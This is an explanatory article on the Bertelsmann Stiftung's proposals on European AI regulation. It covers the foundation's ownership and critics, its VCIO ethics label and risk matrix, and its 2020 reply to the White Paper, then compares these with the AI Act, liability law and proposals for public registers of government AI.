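# The Bertelsmann Stiftung on the EU AI Act and European AI Regulation

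## The foundation and the European rules it comments on

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a private non-profit foundation in Gütersloh, in north-western Germany, that works on education, health, democracy, the economy and European politics. It began publishing on algorithms before the European Union drafted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and has commented on European AI rules ever since.

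### A foundation with a media company behind it

Reinhard Mohn, who had run the Bertelsmann publishing house since 1947 and turned it into an international media group, founded the Bertelsmann Stiftung on 8 February 1977. By the foundation's own account, he wanted it to carry on the owning families' social and cultural engagement and to secure the company's continuity, which is why he made it the majority shareholder. He made the main transfer in 1993, giving it 68.8 percent of the company's capital as non-voting shares, according to *Bertelsmann Stiftung*, a profile by Philea, the European association of foundations.

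According to Bertelsmann's *Shareholder Structure*, four foundations, including the Bertelsmann Stiftung, indirectly hold 80.9 percent of the group's capital, and the Mohn family holds 19.1 percent. A separate company, Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft, controls all voting rights at the general meeting and is mandated to look after the interests of both the foundations and the family. The Bertelsmann Stiftung is therefore funded largely by the group's profits but has no vote of its own at the general meeting.

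Most of its income comes from this holding, and the rest comes from partnerships, the management of its reserves and a few donations, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Operational foundation*. The same page describes the Stiftung as an operating foundation, which makes no grants and spends its money on projects that it starts and as far as possible runs itself. The foundation's own staff therefore choose the questions for the AI work, find the authors and present the results to politicians. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the foundation had 337 employees in 2025 and has spent €2.1 billion on non-profit work since 1977.

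Critics have long objected to this arrangement. Two German books, *Netzwerk der Macht – Bertelsmann* (2007) and *Bertelsmannrepublik Deutschland* (2010), questioned the foundation's charitable status and its closeness to leading politicians. The 2010 book's author called the foundation "undemocratic", according to Safekipedia's online encyclopedia entry *Bertelsmann Stiftung*. Karcher (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Stiftungen*, a critique of foundations as political actors in education. Karcher argues that foundations are unelected, answer only to their founder's will, are often by-products of large companies, and pursue their own politics by criteria that outsiders can hardly see.

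Public records document part of the foundation's access to policymakers. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the foundation's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, puts its lobbying spending in 2025 at between €220,001 and €230,000. It lists 96 people who lobby for the foundation, with a combined time of little more than one full-time post. They include staff from the foundation's AI project and Brigitte Mohn, the founder's daughter, who has chaired the executive board since August 2025. LobbyFacts' profile *Bertelsmann Stiftung*, which has staffing figures for 2022, counts 39 high-level meetings with the European Commission.

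Gunter Thielen, then chair of the foundation's executive board, answered the 2010 book on its behalf. He objected that the book dealt with projects that were years or even decades old. He said the foundation takes part in public debate as many other organisations do, works independently of the company's interests and stays neutral between parties. He added that the tax authorities and the foundation supervisor check it regularly and had found nothing to object to. Elsewhere the foundation says its financial reserves keep it independent of the company's fortunes.

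These replies answer only part of the criticism. A tax audit establishes that a foundation is charitable, but not that its influence is fair. Reserves can cover bad years without changing where the money comes from in good ones. Both books predate the AI work and focus on the foundation's structure and connections. To extend their suspicion to AI policy, critics would need to point to proposals that favour a media group with its own stake in digital law, which none of these critics does.

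### From Ethics of Algorithms to reframe[Tech]

The foundation's first project in the field, Ethics of Algorithms, dealt with algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, meaning software that makes or prepares decisions about people, whether it has learned from data or follows rules that a programmer wrote. The publications in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Project News* include working papers on machines that judge people, a survey showing that Europeans know little about algorithms, and a study arguing that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, would not suffice for monitoring ADM systems. That is an argument for new legislation, and the project took part in the EU's consultation on it in 2020.

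Around 2022 the Bertelsmann Stiftung closed the project and opened a successor, reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good. The foundation explained that much had been written about ethics, but practitioners often brushed the risks aside, and society now needed "concrete and binding efforts" to put the principles into practice. The new project's first priority was to reduce the risks of algorithms, partly by looking for gaps in proposed laws and campaigning for a public register of the AI that German authorities use. Its second was to promote uses that serve the public interest, for instance in welfare organisations.

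On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the project published a revised plan for the next eighteen months. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Strategy update from reframe[Tech]* names four missions:

- a more decentralised digital infrastructure with strong public support, as an alternative to the large technology companies;
- simple tools that help public employees build up AI skills;
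- evidence for effective AI regulation, and a "user-friendly and less bureaucratic" application of the AI Act in Germany;
- careful use of digital technology in the welfare state.

The regulatory mission stems from a practical concern that someone must reconcile the AI Act, which applies one set of rules across all sectors, with Germany's sector-by-sector supervision of its economy. The same document calls for less bureaucracy and criticizes discrimination by AI systems, environmental damage and poor working conditions in the global south. The foundation evidently sees no conflict between wanting less bureaucracy and taking a rather dark view of the industry. On reframe[Tech]'s *Political decision-makers* page, the project promises policymakers concrete suggestions for applying the law that also include the views of civil society.

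### Whose position a text states

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Publikationen*, the project's list of publications, repeatedly lists the foundation as "Hrsg.", the German abbreviation for editor or publisher. That label alone does not show who wrote a publication, and the views in a publication that carries the foundation's name are not necessarily all the foundation's own.

Statements the foundation makes in its own name count most clearly as its position. They include the June 2020 input paper on the Commission's plans, the prefaces to studies, and the posts in which project staff explain what the foundation wants. A signed post, though, may reflect its author's view more than the board's.

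Joint publications are weaker evidence of what the foundation alone believes, because its partners share responsibility for them and the text reflects what they could all agree on. In 2025, for example, the foundation and the think tank interface published *Built for Purpose?*, a brief on whether the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" can achieve their aim.

Commissioned studies need the most care because outside experts write them and the foundation publishes them, as with the AI Act studies it commissioned from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker in 2024 and 2025. The recommendations are the experts'. The foundation's choice of question and expert suggests sympathy, and when it takes up a recommendation in a preface or post, it makes that recommendation its own. When it doesn't comment, it is fair to assume only that it found the proposal worth discussing.

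### The European documents, 2019 to 2026

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the Commission, published voluntary guidelines for trustworthy AI. The Commission moved towards binding law on 19 February 2020 with a White Paper, a consultation document outlining its options. According to Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, the central idea was that AI in high-risk cases such as health, policing and transport should be transparent, traceable and open to human oversight, while makers of lower-risk systems could earn a voluntary label. The Commission asked for comments by 31 May 2020 and later extended the deadline into June.

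The formal proposal for a regulation followed in April 2021. Parliament and Council then made several changes, including a new chapter on the models behind systems such as ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The final text appeared on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Little more than a year later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package to amend and simplify several EU digital laws, including the AI Act. The AI part became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) and has been in force since 27 July. The foundation's studies of 2024 and 2025 therefore discuss an AI Act that has since changed.

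### How the AI Act works

The AI Act follows a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Most systems face hardly any duties. At the other end of the scale, the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

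Between these poles lie the high-risk systems, which the Act permits only under strict duties. A system can acquire this status by two routes.

Article 6(1) defines the product route by reference to Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. The route covers AI that is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo an outside conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Under the 2026 amendment, a component that only assists the user or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery into the part of Annex I where sectoral law, rather than the AI Act, will contain most of the requirements.

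Under the use route, set out in Article 6(2) and Annex III, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, lists eight areas. Three concern the power of the state: policing, the courts, and migration and border control. The others are schooling, work, access to essential services, critical infrastructure and biometrics. A system in one of these areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

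The transparency duties under Article 50 can apply to a system whether or not it is high-risk. As the Knowledge Centre Data & Society explains, users must be told that they are talking to a chatbot, deepfakes must be recognisable as such, and synthetic content must be marked. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many purposes and underlie many products. Their developers must document them, inform the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models have further duties, such as testing for systemic risks.

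The Act divides most of these duties between two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it in the course of its work. In the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) compiled, Article 2 covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

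Suppose a company sells an employer a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Commission names CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, so the program falls under Annex III. The exemption for harmless systems will rarely help the seller, because it excludes systems that profile people, and scoring candidates on their personal data normally counts as profiling.

The seller, as provider, has most of the duties. It must run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. It must also examine its training data, because a program trained on ten years of hiring decisions, for instance, may have learned the prejudices in them. The provider may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to test for this, but only under tight safeguards and if other data will not do. It must write technical documentation (smaller companies may use a simplified form), build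 in automatic logs, supply instructions and design the program so that a person can oversee it. For recruitment software, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It then registers the product in the EU database, monitors it after sale and reports serious incidents.

The employer, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the program performs and keep the logs. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved, and a rejected candidate can ask for an explanation of the part the system played in the decision. An employer that substantially modifies the program, or resells it under its own name, takes on the duties of a provider.

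A town hall that uses AI to rank job applicants must first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, setting out whom the system affects, how it could harm them and what will happen if it does. An ordinary private firm does not have to, even if the software and the risk to applicants are the same. Since the 2026 amendment, the town hall may refer to or copy the relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of writing them again.

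### What applies in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties in this example applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The legislators postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for the Act, on quality management. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

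| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
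| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) available in every member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

Some systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules even after the later dates. If the ranking program is on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the company may keep selling copies of the same version. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore rank applicants with an old program well into the 2030s without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the program's design does not change significantly.

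## The 2020 proposals on AI principles and the White Paper

The April 2019 guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and they set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Hardly anyone objects to these requirements, which is part of the difficulty, because two companies can both promise transparency but mean quite different things by it. Outsiders then cannot tell whether either company has kept its promise.

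The expert group received more than 500 comments on its first draft, according to *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a note by the German civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst. No formal comment by the Bertelsmann Stiftung has been found. The foundation published nine principles of its own, the Algo.Rules, in April 2019. In *From principles to practice* (2020), a Bertelsmann Stiftung post from April 2020, two members of the project team conceded that they too were struggling to put their principles into practice. They proposed measurement as a solution, arguing that vague principles leave developers uncertain what to do and oversight bodies with nothing to check.

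This criticism is a little hard on the guidelines, which included a list of questions for developers that the European Commission opened a pilot phase to test. But the list did not provide a way to grade the answers, which the foundation wanted.

### How a value becomes a grade

The post introduced a working paper with almost the same title, the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). The foundation led this group with VDE, a German engineering association that also sets technical standards. The other members included computer scientists, philosophers and physicists. Their method, VCIO, is named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as justice, and its criteria define when a system fulfils or violates it. Criteria usually can't be observed directly, so the indicators are questions about them, and the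 observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

For transparency, the group proposes three criteria: disclosure of where the data come from, disclosure of the model's properties, and accessibility. The group derives twelve indicators from these. One indicator under the first criterion is whether the data's origin is documented. At best, the developer logs all training and operating data and tracks versions. At the middle level, an intermediary such as the data supplier does this. At worst, nobody controls or documents the data. An indicator for accessibility is who can see information about the data and the model. The possible answers range from everyone, to the people directly affected, to regulators and courts only, to nobody.

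The answers are used to produce a label modelled on the EU's energy label for household appliances, with a letter from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Justice includes the working conditions of the people who label training data, often for very little money. Human oversight, the first of the seven requirements in the EU guidelines, has no letter but is included in the group's separate risk assessment.

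The group recommends combining the answers for each value into one letter by setting minimum requirements instead of averaging, so that a failure on one indicator lowers the grade for the whole value. If a program earns an A for documenting its data but a G because nobody outside the company may see the documentation, an average would give it a D, while the group's method gives it a G. The group rejects averaging because the indicators depend on each other. For example, checking a system for bias achieves nothing if the company then does nothing about the bias. The group acknowledges that, under this method, a company gains nothing by improving one indicator while another holds the grade down. Adding a plus sign to the letter might help.

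The letters look more objective than they are. The group stresses that no level follows logically from the one above it, and that people have to negotiate each step. It borrows an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, in which residents who drink from a lake want less phosphate in it than the anglers do, because the fish need some. Both care about water quality, and measuring the phosphate cannot settle which of them is right. Measurement therefore moves the argument from the value to the criteria and thresholds, which at least makes it more specific.

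The group wants a system to receive its label rating before anyone uses it, regardless of the purpose, yet some indicators concern the organisation that uses the system, such as whether there is a body to settle disputes about transparency. A developer cannot answer that in advance for every customer. The group calls its examples a work in progress that is not detailed enough for direct use, and it leaves open who should award the grades. Its first idea was independent assessment for A to D and self-declaration for the rest.

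The method has had modest influence. In 2022 VDE published a version of it as a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, which has less standing than a formal standard. *Leitfaden Digitale Verwaltung* (Biegelbauer, Schlarb et al., 2024), a voluntary guide for Austrian civil servants, covers the method in a short section of its chapter on impact assessment, alongside several other tools. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists it, though a listing is weak evidence of use. The EU has not introduced a graded label. High-risk systems will instead carry the CE mark, the kind of yes-or-no seal the foundation had wanted to avoid.

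### The reply to the White Paper

The working paper was a joint product. Two months later, on 10 June 2020, the Bertelsmann Stiftung submitted its own input paper, *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust*, to the consultation on the White Paper. The input paper took up the working paper's label and risk classes, welcomed a single European approach and agreed that duties should depend on risk. Its twelve recommendations fall into three groups.

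The first three proposals concern the scope of regulation. The foundation wanted it to cover systems with fixed rules as well as machine learning, to classify uses by their effect on society, and to apply to the organisation around a system as well as the code. The next four concern existing law: closing a gap in the GDPR, explaining decisions to the people affected, clarifying liability, and revisiting the EU's fragmented anti-discrimination rules. The last five, which legislation alone cannot deliver, are better-funded oversight bodies and watchdogs, the ethics label, new procurement standards with a public register, training for officials and citizens, and support for a more diverse technology sector.

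The foundation repeatedly argued that Europe already had law to build on. It saw no need for new fundamental rights and thought that much of the work lay in applying and enforcing existing law. Four of its demands can be compared with the law of December 2026. Where the two agree, the foundation was not necessarily the cause, since many other organisations answered the same consultation.

### Systems with fixed rules

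The foundation's first recommendation was that the rules cover software whether or not it uses machine learning. A simple formula that decides who receives a benefit can affect people's lives more than a sophisticated neural network on a production line, which may not affect any citizen at all. The foundation also recommended additional duties, such as documenting changes to the code and explaining complex models, where machine learning creates additional problems.

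Later that year, the foundation and the Jacques Delors Centre published Maarja Kask's six-page brief, *A European approach to regulating AI*, which criticised the White Paper on different grounds. Kask (2020) argued that AI could be expected to help Europe through the pandemic and the recovery only if the Commission explained what it meant by AI and was clear about its investment plan, and if member states also contributed money. Kask and the foundation both saw a problem with scope, but the foundation's proposal makes the definition of AI much less important because the law would cover all automated decisions about people, whether or not they count as AI.

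The foundation would place software with little effect on people in the lowest risk class, where it would face no additional duties. This is the foundation's answer to the objection that such a broad law would cover every tax calculator and every spreadsheet with a formula. The broad scope is acceptable only if software can be sorted into these classes quickly and reliably.

The EU chose a narrower scope. Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The recitals, the explanatory part of the Act, exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A program that awards fixed points for income and family size, and grants a benefit if the total exceeds a threshold, therefore normally does not count as AI. The recitals include logic-based systems that draw conclusions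 from encoded knowledge, so an expert system for medical diagnosis can count as AI even if it learned nothing from data.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 on this definition also exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple predictions such as a historical average, and some uses of linear and logistic regression. Lenders have long built credit scores with logistic regression, so a lender could argue that its scoring tool is not AI, even though a rejected applicant would be no better off. The foundation wanted to avoid this kind of distinction. The GDPR still applies to such software, whatever technique it uses.

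### Risky sectors or harmful uses

In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed that an application would have to meet two criteria to count as high-risk. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and it had to be risky in itself. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first criterion but normally not the second. Some uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any sector.

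In *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch called this passage "slightly tautological" because it defines high risk as significant risk in sectors with significant risks. The foundation objected that a list of sectors will miss harmful uses in other sectors. It recommended a matrix by the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, which the AI Ethics Impact Group had set out in the working paper.

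The horizontal axis of the matrix shows the intensity of potential harm: the effect on fundamental rights and equality, the number of people affected, and the danger to society as a whole. The group rejects multiplying damage by probability, because that would rate a likely soaking without an umbrella the same as an unlikely nuclear accident. The vertical axis shows how much people depend on the decision, based on whether a human can overrule the system, whether people can switch to another system or avoid it altogether, and whether they can challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm can therefore be harmless when it picks clothing advertisements and dangerous when it controls access to medicines.

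The input paper leaves room for four or five classes, while the working paper settles on five.

| Class | What the AI Ethics Impact Group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rating and no permanent controls; a later check in doubtful cases |
| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision |
| 2 | Disclosure of input data to an audience the regulator chooses, and quality figures that authorities can recalculate |
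| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with information that experts can verify in a reasonable time |
| 4 | No algorithmic decision-making |

Under the White Paper, it is uncertain whether the main duties would have applied to a tool that scores people's creditworthiness. The Commission did not give finance as an example sector, and if the final list had left it out, the tool would have been exempt from those duties however badly it treated people. The Commission could still have added it as an exception, since it was considering further uses that affect consumer rights. The matrix gives a clearer answer. A poor score can prevent someone from getting a loan or a flat, the scoring covers millions of people, and few of them can choose which agency scores them. That suggests class 2, or class 3 if people do not know about the scoring. The input paper names credit agencies as deserving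 more scrutiny than production lines.

A camera that checks finished factory parts for scratches would be low-risk under both approaches. It would probably meet neither of the Commission's criteria for high risk, and it falls into class 0 of the matrix. If the factory used the same camera to rate its workers, the risk would be higher under both. The White Paper treats uses that affect workers' rights as high-risk even if they do not meet the two criteria, and the matrix takes into account the harm to workers and their dependence on their employer.

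The White Paper's binary test and Krafft and Zweig's matrix differ less than the foundation's contrast between them suggests. The White Paper mentions effects that people cannot reasonably avoid as one sign of a risky use, which is close to the matrix's vertical axis. The two approaches differ mainly in the number of risk classes and in the White Paper's sector list, which restricts the uses that can count as high-risk. The Commission's approach also has an advantage here, because a company can read a list, whereas somebody has to draw the lines between classes in the matrix. The group leaves that to regulators and admits that some vagueness remains.

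The AI Act has dropped the sector test and instead lists specific high-risk uses in Annex III. One is evaluating people's creditworthiness, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. The scoring tool is therefore high-risk if it counts as AI, and even a private lender that uses it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The foundation had asked for such assessments in the higher risk classes. The high-risk duties don't apply to the camera that looks for scratches unless it is a safety component of a regulated product.

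The ideas behind the matrix also appear in the Act. Under Article 7 the Commission can add uses to Annex III, and it must consider the intensity of the harm, the number of people affected, whether they can opt out, whether a human can override the system and how easily someone can correct the outcome. These factors cover almost everything on Krafft and Zweig's two axes, but the Commission uses them to change the list, not to grade individual systems. All high-risk systems face broadly the same requirements, whereas the matrix would have distinguished three levels between no duties and a ban. The Act does not apply to military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, the working paper's example for class 4.

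### When a human signs off on the result

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but the person affected can usually demand that a human look at the case. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can claim that the right doesn't apply when a human approved the decision, even if a clerk took only ten seconds to accept a program's recommendation to reject an application.

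The Bertelsmann Stiftung based its criticism on a study it had commissioned from the legal scholar Mario Martini. The study, published in January 2020, examined five uses of ADM systems, including predictive policing and the allocation of university places. The GDPR often set relevant limits, but considerable legal uncertainty remained where decisions were only partly automated. The foundation wanted the upcoming GDPR review to address this uncertainty.

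The first important step was the EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed had asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the person could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank does not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not be accountable for the decision.

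This closes much of the gap for credit scoring, and the reasoning extends to other cases in which one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. National courts still have to decide what counts as "strongly". Article 22 does not apply if a clerk really does weigh the score against other evidence.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it applies even if a human made the final choice. A rejected job applicant could use it, for example. This comes close to the foundation's demand for comprehensible explanations, but the right covers only the uses in Annex III, and nobody can rely on it yet.

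### Liability and the burden of proof

The foundation made two demands on liability. It wanted the law to specify which responsibilities lie with the producer of an ADM system and which the producer shares with the organisation that uses it, especially since the EU had no common framework for services. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that the vendor would have to justify the system instead of the person affected having to prove a fault. It modelled this reversal on the EU's non-discrimination law, which shifts the burden once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination.

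In the White Paper, the European Commission also noted that victims may struggle to prove a defect, the damage and the link between the two, and it asked for views on adapting the burden of proof. The Commission later planned liability rules as an initiative separate from the AI Act.

That initiative led to two proposals, only one of which was adopted. The other, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. It would have eased the victim's burden of proof without fully reversing it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

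The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is at least likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

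How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. If the factory's quality check misses a cracked brake disc and a driver is injured, the driver can claim against the manufacturer of the brake or the car without showing what went wrong in the inspection software. The person with the wrong credit score cannot claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination as such. That person has to rely on the GDPR, on national law, or, if the score disadvantages a protected group, on non-discrimination law. Under non-discrimination law the burden of proof can shift, but normally to the lender, whereas the foundation had wanted to place it on the vendor.

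## Public-sector AI and the case for a public register

The Bertelsmann Stiftung treats the state's use of algorithms as a special case for two reasons. First, someone claiming a state benefit usually has only one office to apply to, whereas a customer who distrusts one bank's scoring software can try another bank. Such dependence raises the risk class in the matrix that the foundation recommended in June 2020. Second, if an office buys software whose workings the vendor treats as a trade secret, the office cannot fully explain its own decisions, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

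### What the foundation asked of authorities in 2020

The Bertelsmann Stiftung proposed to deal with secrecy through the purchase contract. EU procurement rules would oblige vendors to help authorities make their systems transparent and open to audit. Vendors would also waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that hindered a full audit. An authority has the most leverage before it signs, so the contract is a sensible place for the rule. The waiver need not make the code public, since an auditor can read it in confidence. But the input paper does not specify who may carry out the audit.

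The foundation wanted compulsory technology impact assessments in the higher risk classes, and training for the staff who decide whether to introduce a system and for those who work with it. It warned that without a basic understanding of AI, the public sector might do more harm than good. The caseworker who signs off on a result would also have to explain to the person affected how the decision was made.

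A public register would list every public-sector system that may have a significant impact on society, along with its provider, its goals and the results of its impact assessment. Even a points formula with fixed rules could be listed. Someone must decide which impacts count as significant, and if each office judges its own systems, an office with a questionable system has a good reason to call the impact small.

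### Weeke's study of a German register

In November 2022 the foundation commissioned the Institut für Innovation und Technik to find out whether Germany could introduce a register. The institute held interviews and workshops with officials from all levels of government, civil society groups, researchers, IT companies and experts on foreign registers. *Transparente digitale Verwaltung* (Weeke 2023) presented the results. The imprint lists Weeke and the project's head, Julia Gundlach, as responsible for the publication, and Gundlach calls a register an important step in her preface. The study is therefore closer to the foundation's own position than the work it commissions from outside lawyers.

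Most of the foreign evidence comes from the Netherlands. Amsterdam opened a register in 2020 that covers each system's purpose, data, human oversight and risk management, and lets residents comment. Entries were voluntary, and the register had four by 2023. Rotterdam followed in 2021 with six entries and different fields, which made the two cities' registers hard to compare.

The Dutch national register grew out of a scandal over childcare benefits. Between 2013 and 2019 the tax authority wrongly demanded benefits back in more than 20,000 cases. Its algorithms had treated dual nationality and "foreign-sounding names" as signs of possible fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, and the next government opened the central register in December 2022. By September 2023 the register had 166 entries, 27 of them from Amsterdam.

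Weeke concludes that a central register attracts more entries than local ones. Amsterdam's increase from four entries to 27 supports this, although political pressure after the scandal may explain part of it. The Dutch figures fit less well with Weeke's conclusion that a voluntary register would most likely fail in Germany, because the Dutch national register was also voluntary. But the 166 registered systems may be a small share of those Dutch authorities use.

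For Germany, Weeke recommends a single register with a federal body in charge, preferably based on a law. An IT company would host it, and authorities would get a hotline, training and written guides. For the register's fields, Weeke recommends building on the Dutch model and on a standard that cities in the Eurocities network, including Mannheim, developed together, and does not draw up a new list. Weeke also quotes five items that AlgorithmWatch proposed: the system's purpose and place in the decision process, the parties involved, the basics of the decision model, the methods, and the arrangements for quality, security and data protection.

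In the workshops, supporters also differed on what they wanted from a register. Outside experts hoped to prevent discrimination, while officials mainly wanted to see what other offices were doing and perhaps copy it. Officials feared that a register would take staff time they did not have, and one participant warned of a "bureaucracy monster". IT companies worried about trade secrets, and authorities reserved the right to keep sensitive uses such as police work out of the register.

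Some participants doubted that German authorities had enough AI to fill a public register. But the federal government had listed more than 100 applications in twelve ministries and their agencies when it answered questions from the Left party's parliamentary group in 2022 and 2023. The government compiled this list only because an opposition party asked, which is an argument for a register.

### A benefits tool under the AI Act

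Suppose a city uses a model that compares new benefit claims with past cases and flags unusual claims for a caseworker to check. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. This tool is therefore very likely high-risk, especially if it profiles claimants.

Before first use, the city must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires it to describe the procedure in which it will use the tool, the period and frequency of use, the groups affected, the specific harms they could suffer, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The city might find that the model often flags large families because their claims look unusual, which delays their payments. It could then set a deadline for checks and have caseworkers examine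 a random sample of unflagged claims for comparison. The city notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but doesn't need its approval, and the Act doesn't require the city to consult claimants.

The city must also check that the provider has registered the product in the EU database, and may not use the product if it isn't registered. If it is, the city adds its own entry, linked to the provider's.

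In May 2025 AlgorithmWatch published a proposal for a German register that would contain more information than the EU database. In *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland*, Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta (2025) call the information in the EU database rudimentary. The table shows what a resident could learn about the city's tool from the EU database and from the proposed German register.

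| Question | EU database | Register proposed by Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it? | The city's name and contact details | The same, with the city's role under the AI Act |
| What does it do? | The provider's description of purpose, inputs and logic | Purpose and effects, inputs and logic, in plain language |
| What could go wrong? | Summaries of the impact assessments on fundamental rights and, where required, data protection | Identified risks, measures against them and the results of both assessments |
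| Since when? | Whether the product is on the market or in service | Dates on which the city switched it on and off |

"Rudimentary" is a little harsh, since the provider has to describe the inputs and the logic. But the provider writes one description for all its customers, so a resident will not learn from it what this city does with a flagged claim. The German proposal is also limited, because it covers only the general kinds of data and leaves out details of the training data. Residents would learn that a model uses nationality as a warning sign only if the city said so clearly.

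The AI Act contains nothing like the foundation's procurement rule. Supervisory authorities can demand documentation and, in narrow circumstances, source code, but they must keep both confidential. A city that wants its own audit still has to negotiate one with the vendor.

### What stays outside the database

Entries for high-risk uses in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the database that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can read. These entries are shorter and omit the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. Some other systems are not entered in the database.

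| System | Place in the EU database |
|---|---|
| Model that flags benefit claims | Public section |
| Tool that helps officials examine asylum applications | Closed section |
| AI safety component in the water supply | None; registration at national level |
| Chatbot for questions about vehicle tax | None; not high-risk |
| Analysis of money-laundering reports by a financial intelligence unit | None; the recitals say it is not a high-risk law enforcement use |
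| Early warning of crises for the armed forces | None; outside the Act |
| Points formula written entirely by people | None; not AI under the Act |

The examples of the chatbot, the money-laundering analysis and the military early warning come from the federal government's answers to the Left party. Weeke also mentions migration forecasts and situation reports for civil protection. These five include some of the state's more sensitive uses of AI, but probably none of them would have a public entry.

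The timing of the registration duty widens the gap. The duty takes effect only with the other high-risk rules, and a benefits tool already on the market by then may not need an entry until August 2030.

### The dispute over a wider register

Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues want German law to require a public register entry for every AI system that authorities use in their regular work, whatever its risk. They argue that people cannot avoid the state's decisions, and that even systems outside the high-risk category can affect how people deal with authorities. An authority that wants to keep a system secret would have to justify this case by case to the register's supervisor, and the police and border control would get no blanket exemption. The supervisor could impose sanctions, up to and including fines, on authorities that do not correct faulty entries.

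The proposal is narrower than it sounds. It adopts the AI Act's definition of AI, so the register would exclude the points formula that the foundation wanted to include in 2020. It also leaves out pilot projects, on the grounds that they change often and would clutter the register. An office could therefore keep a benefits tool off the register by continuing to call it a pilot, even if the tool already affects claimants.

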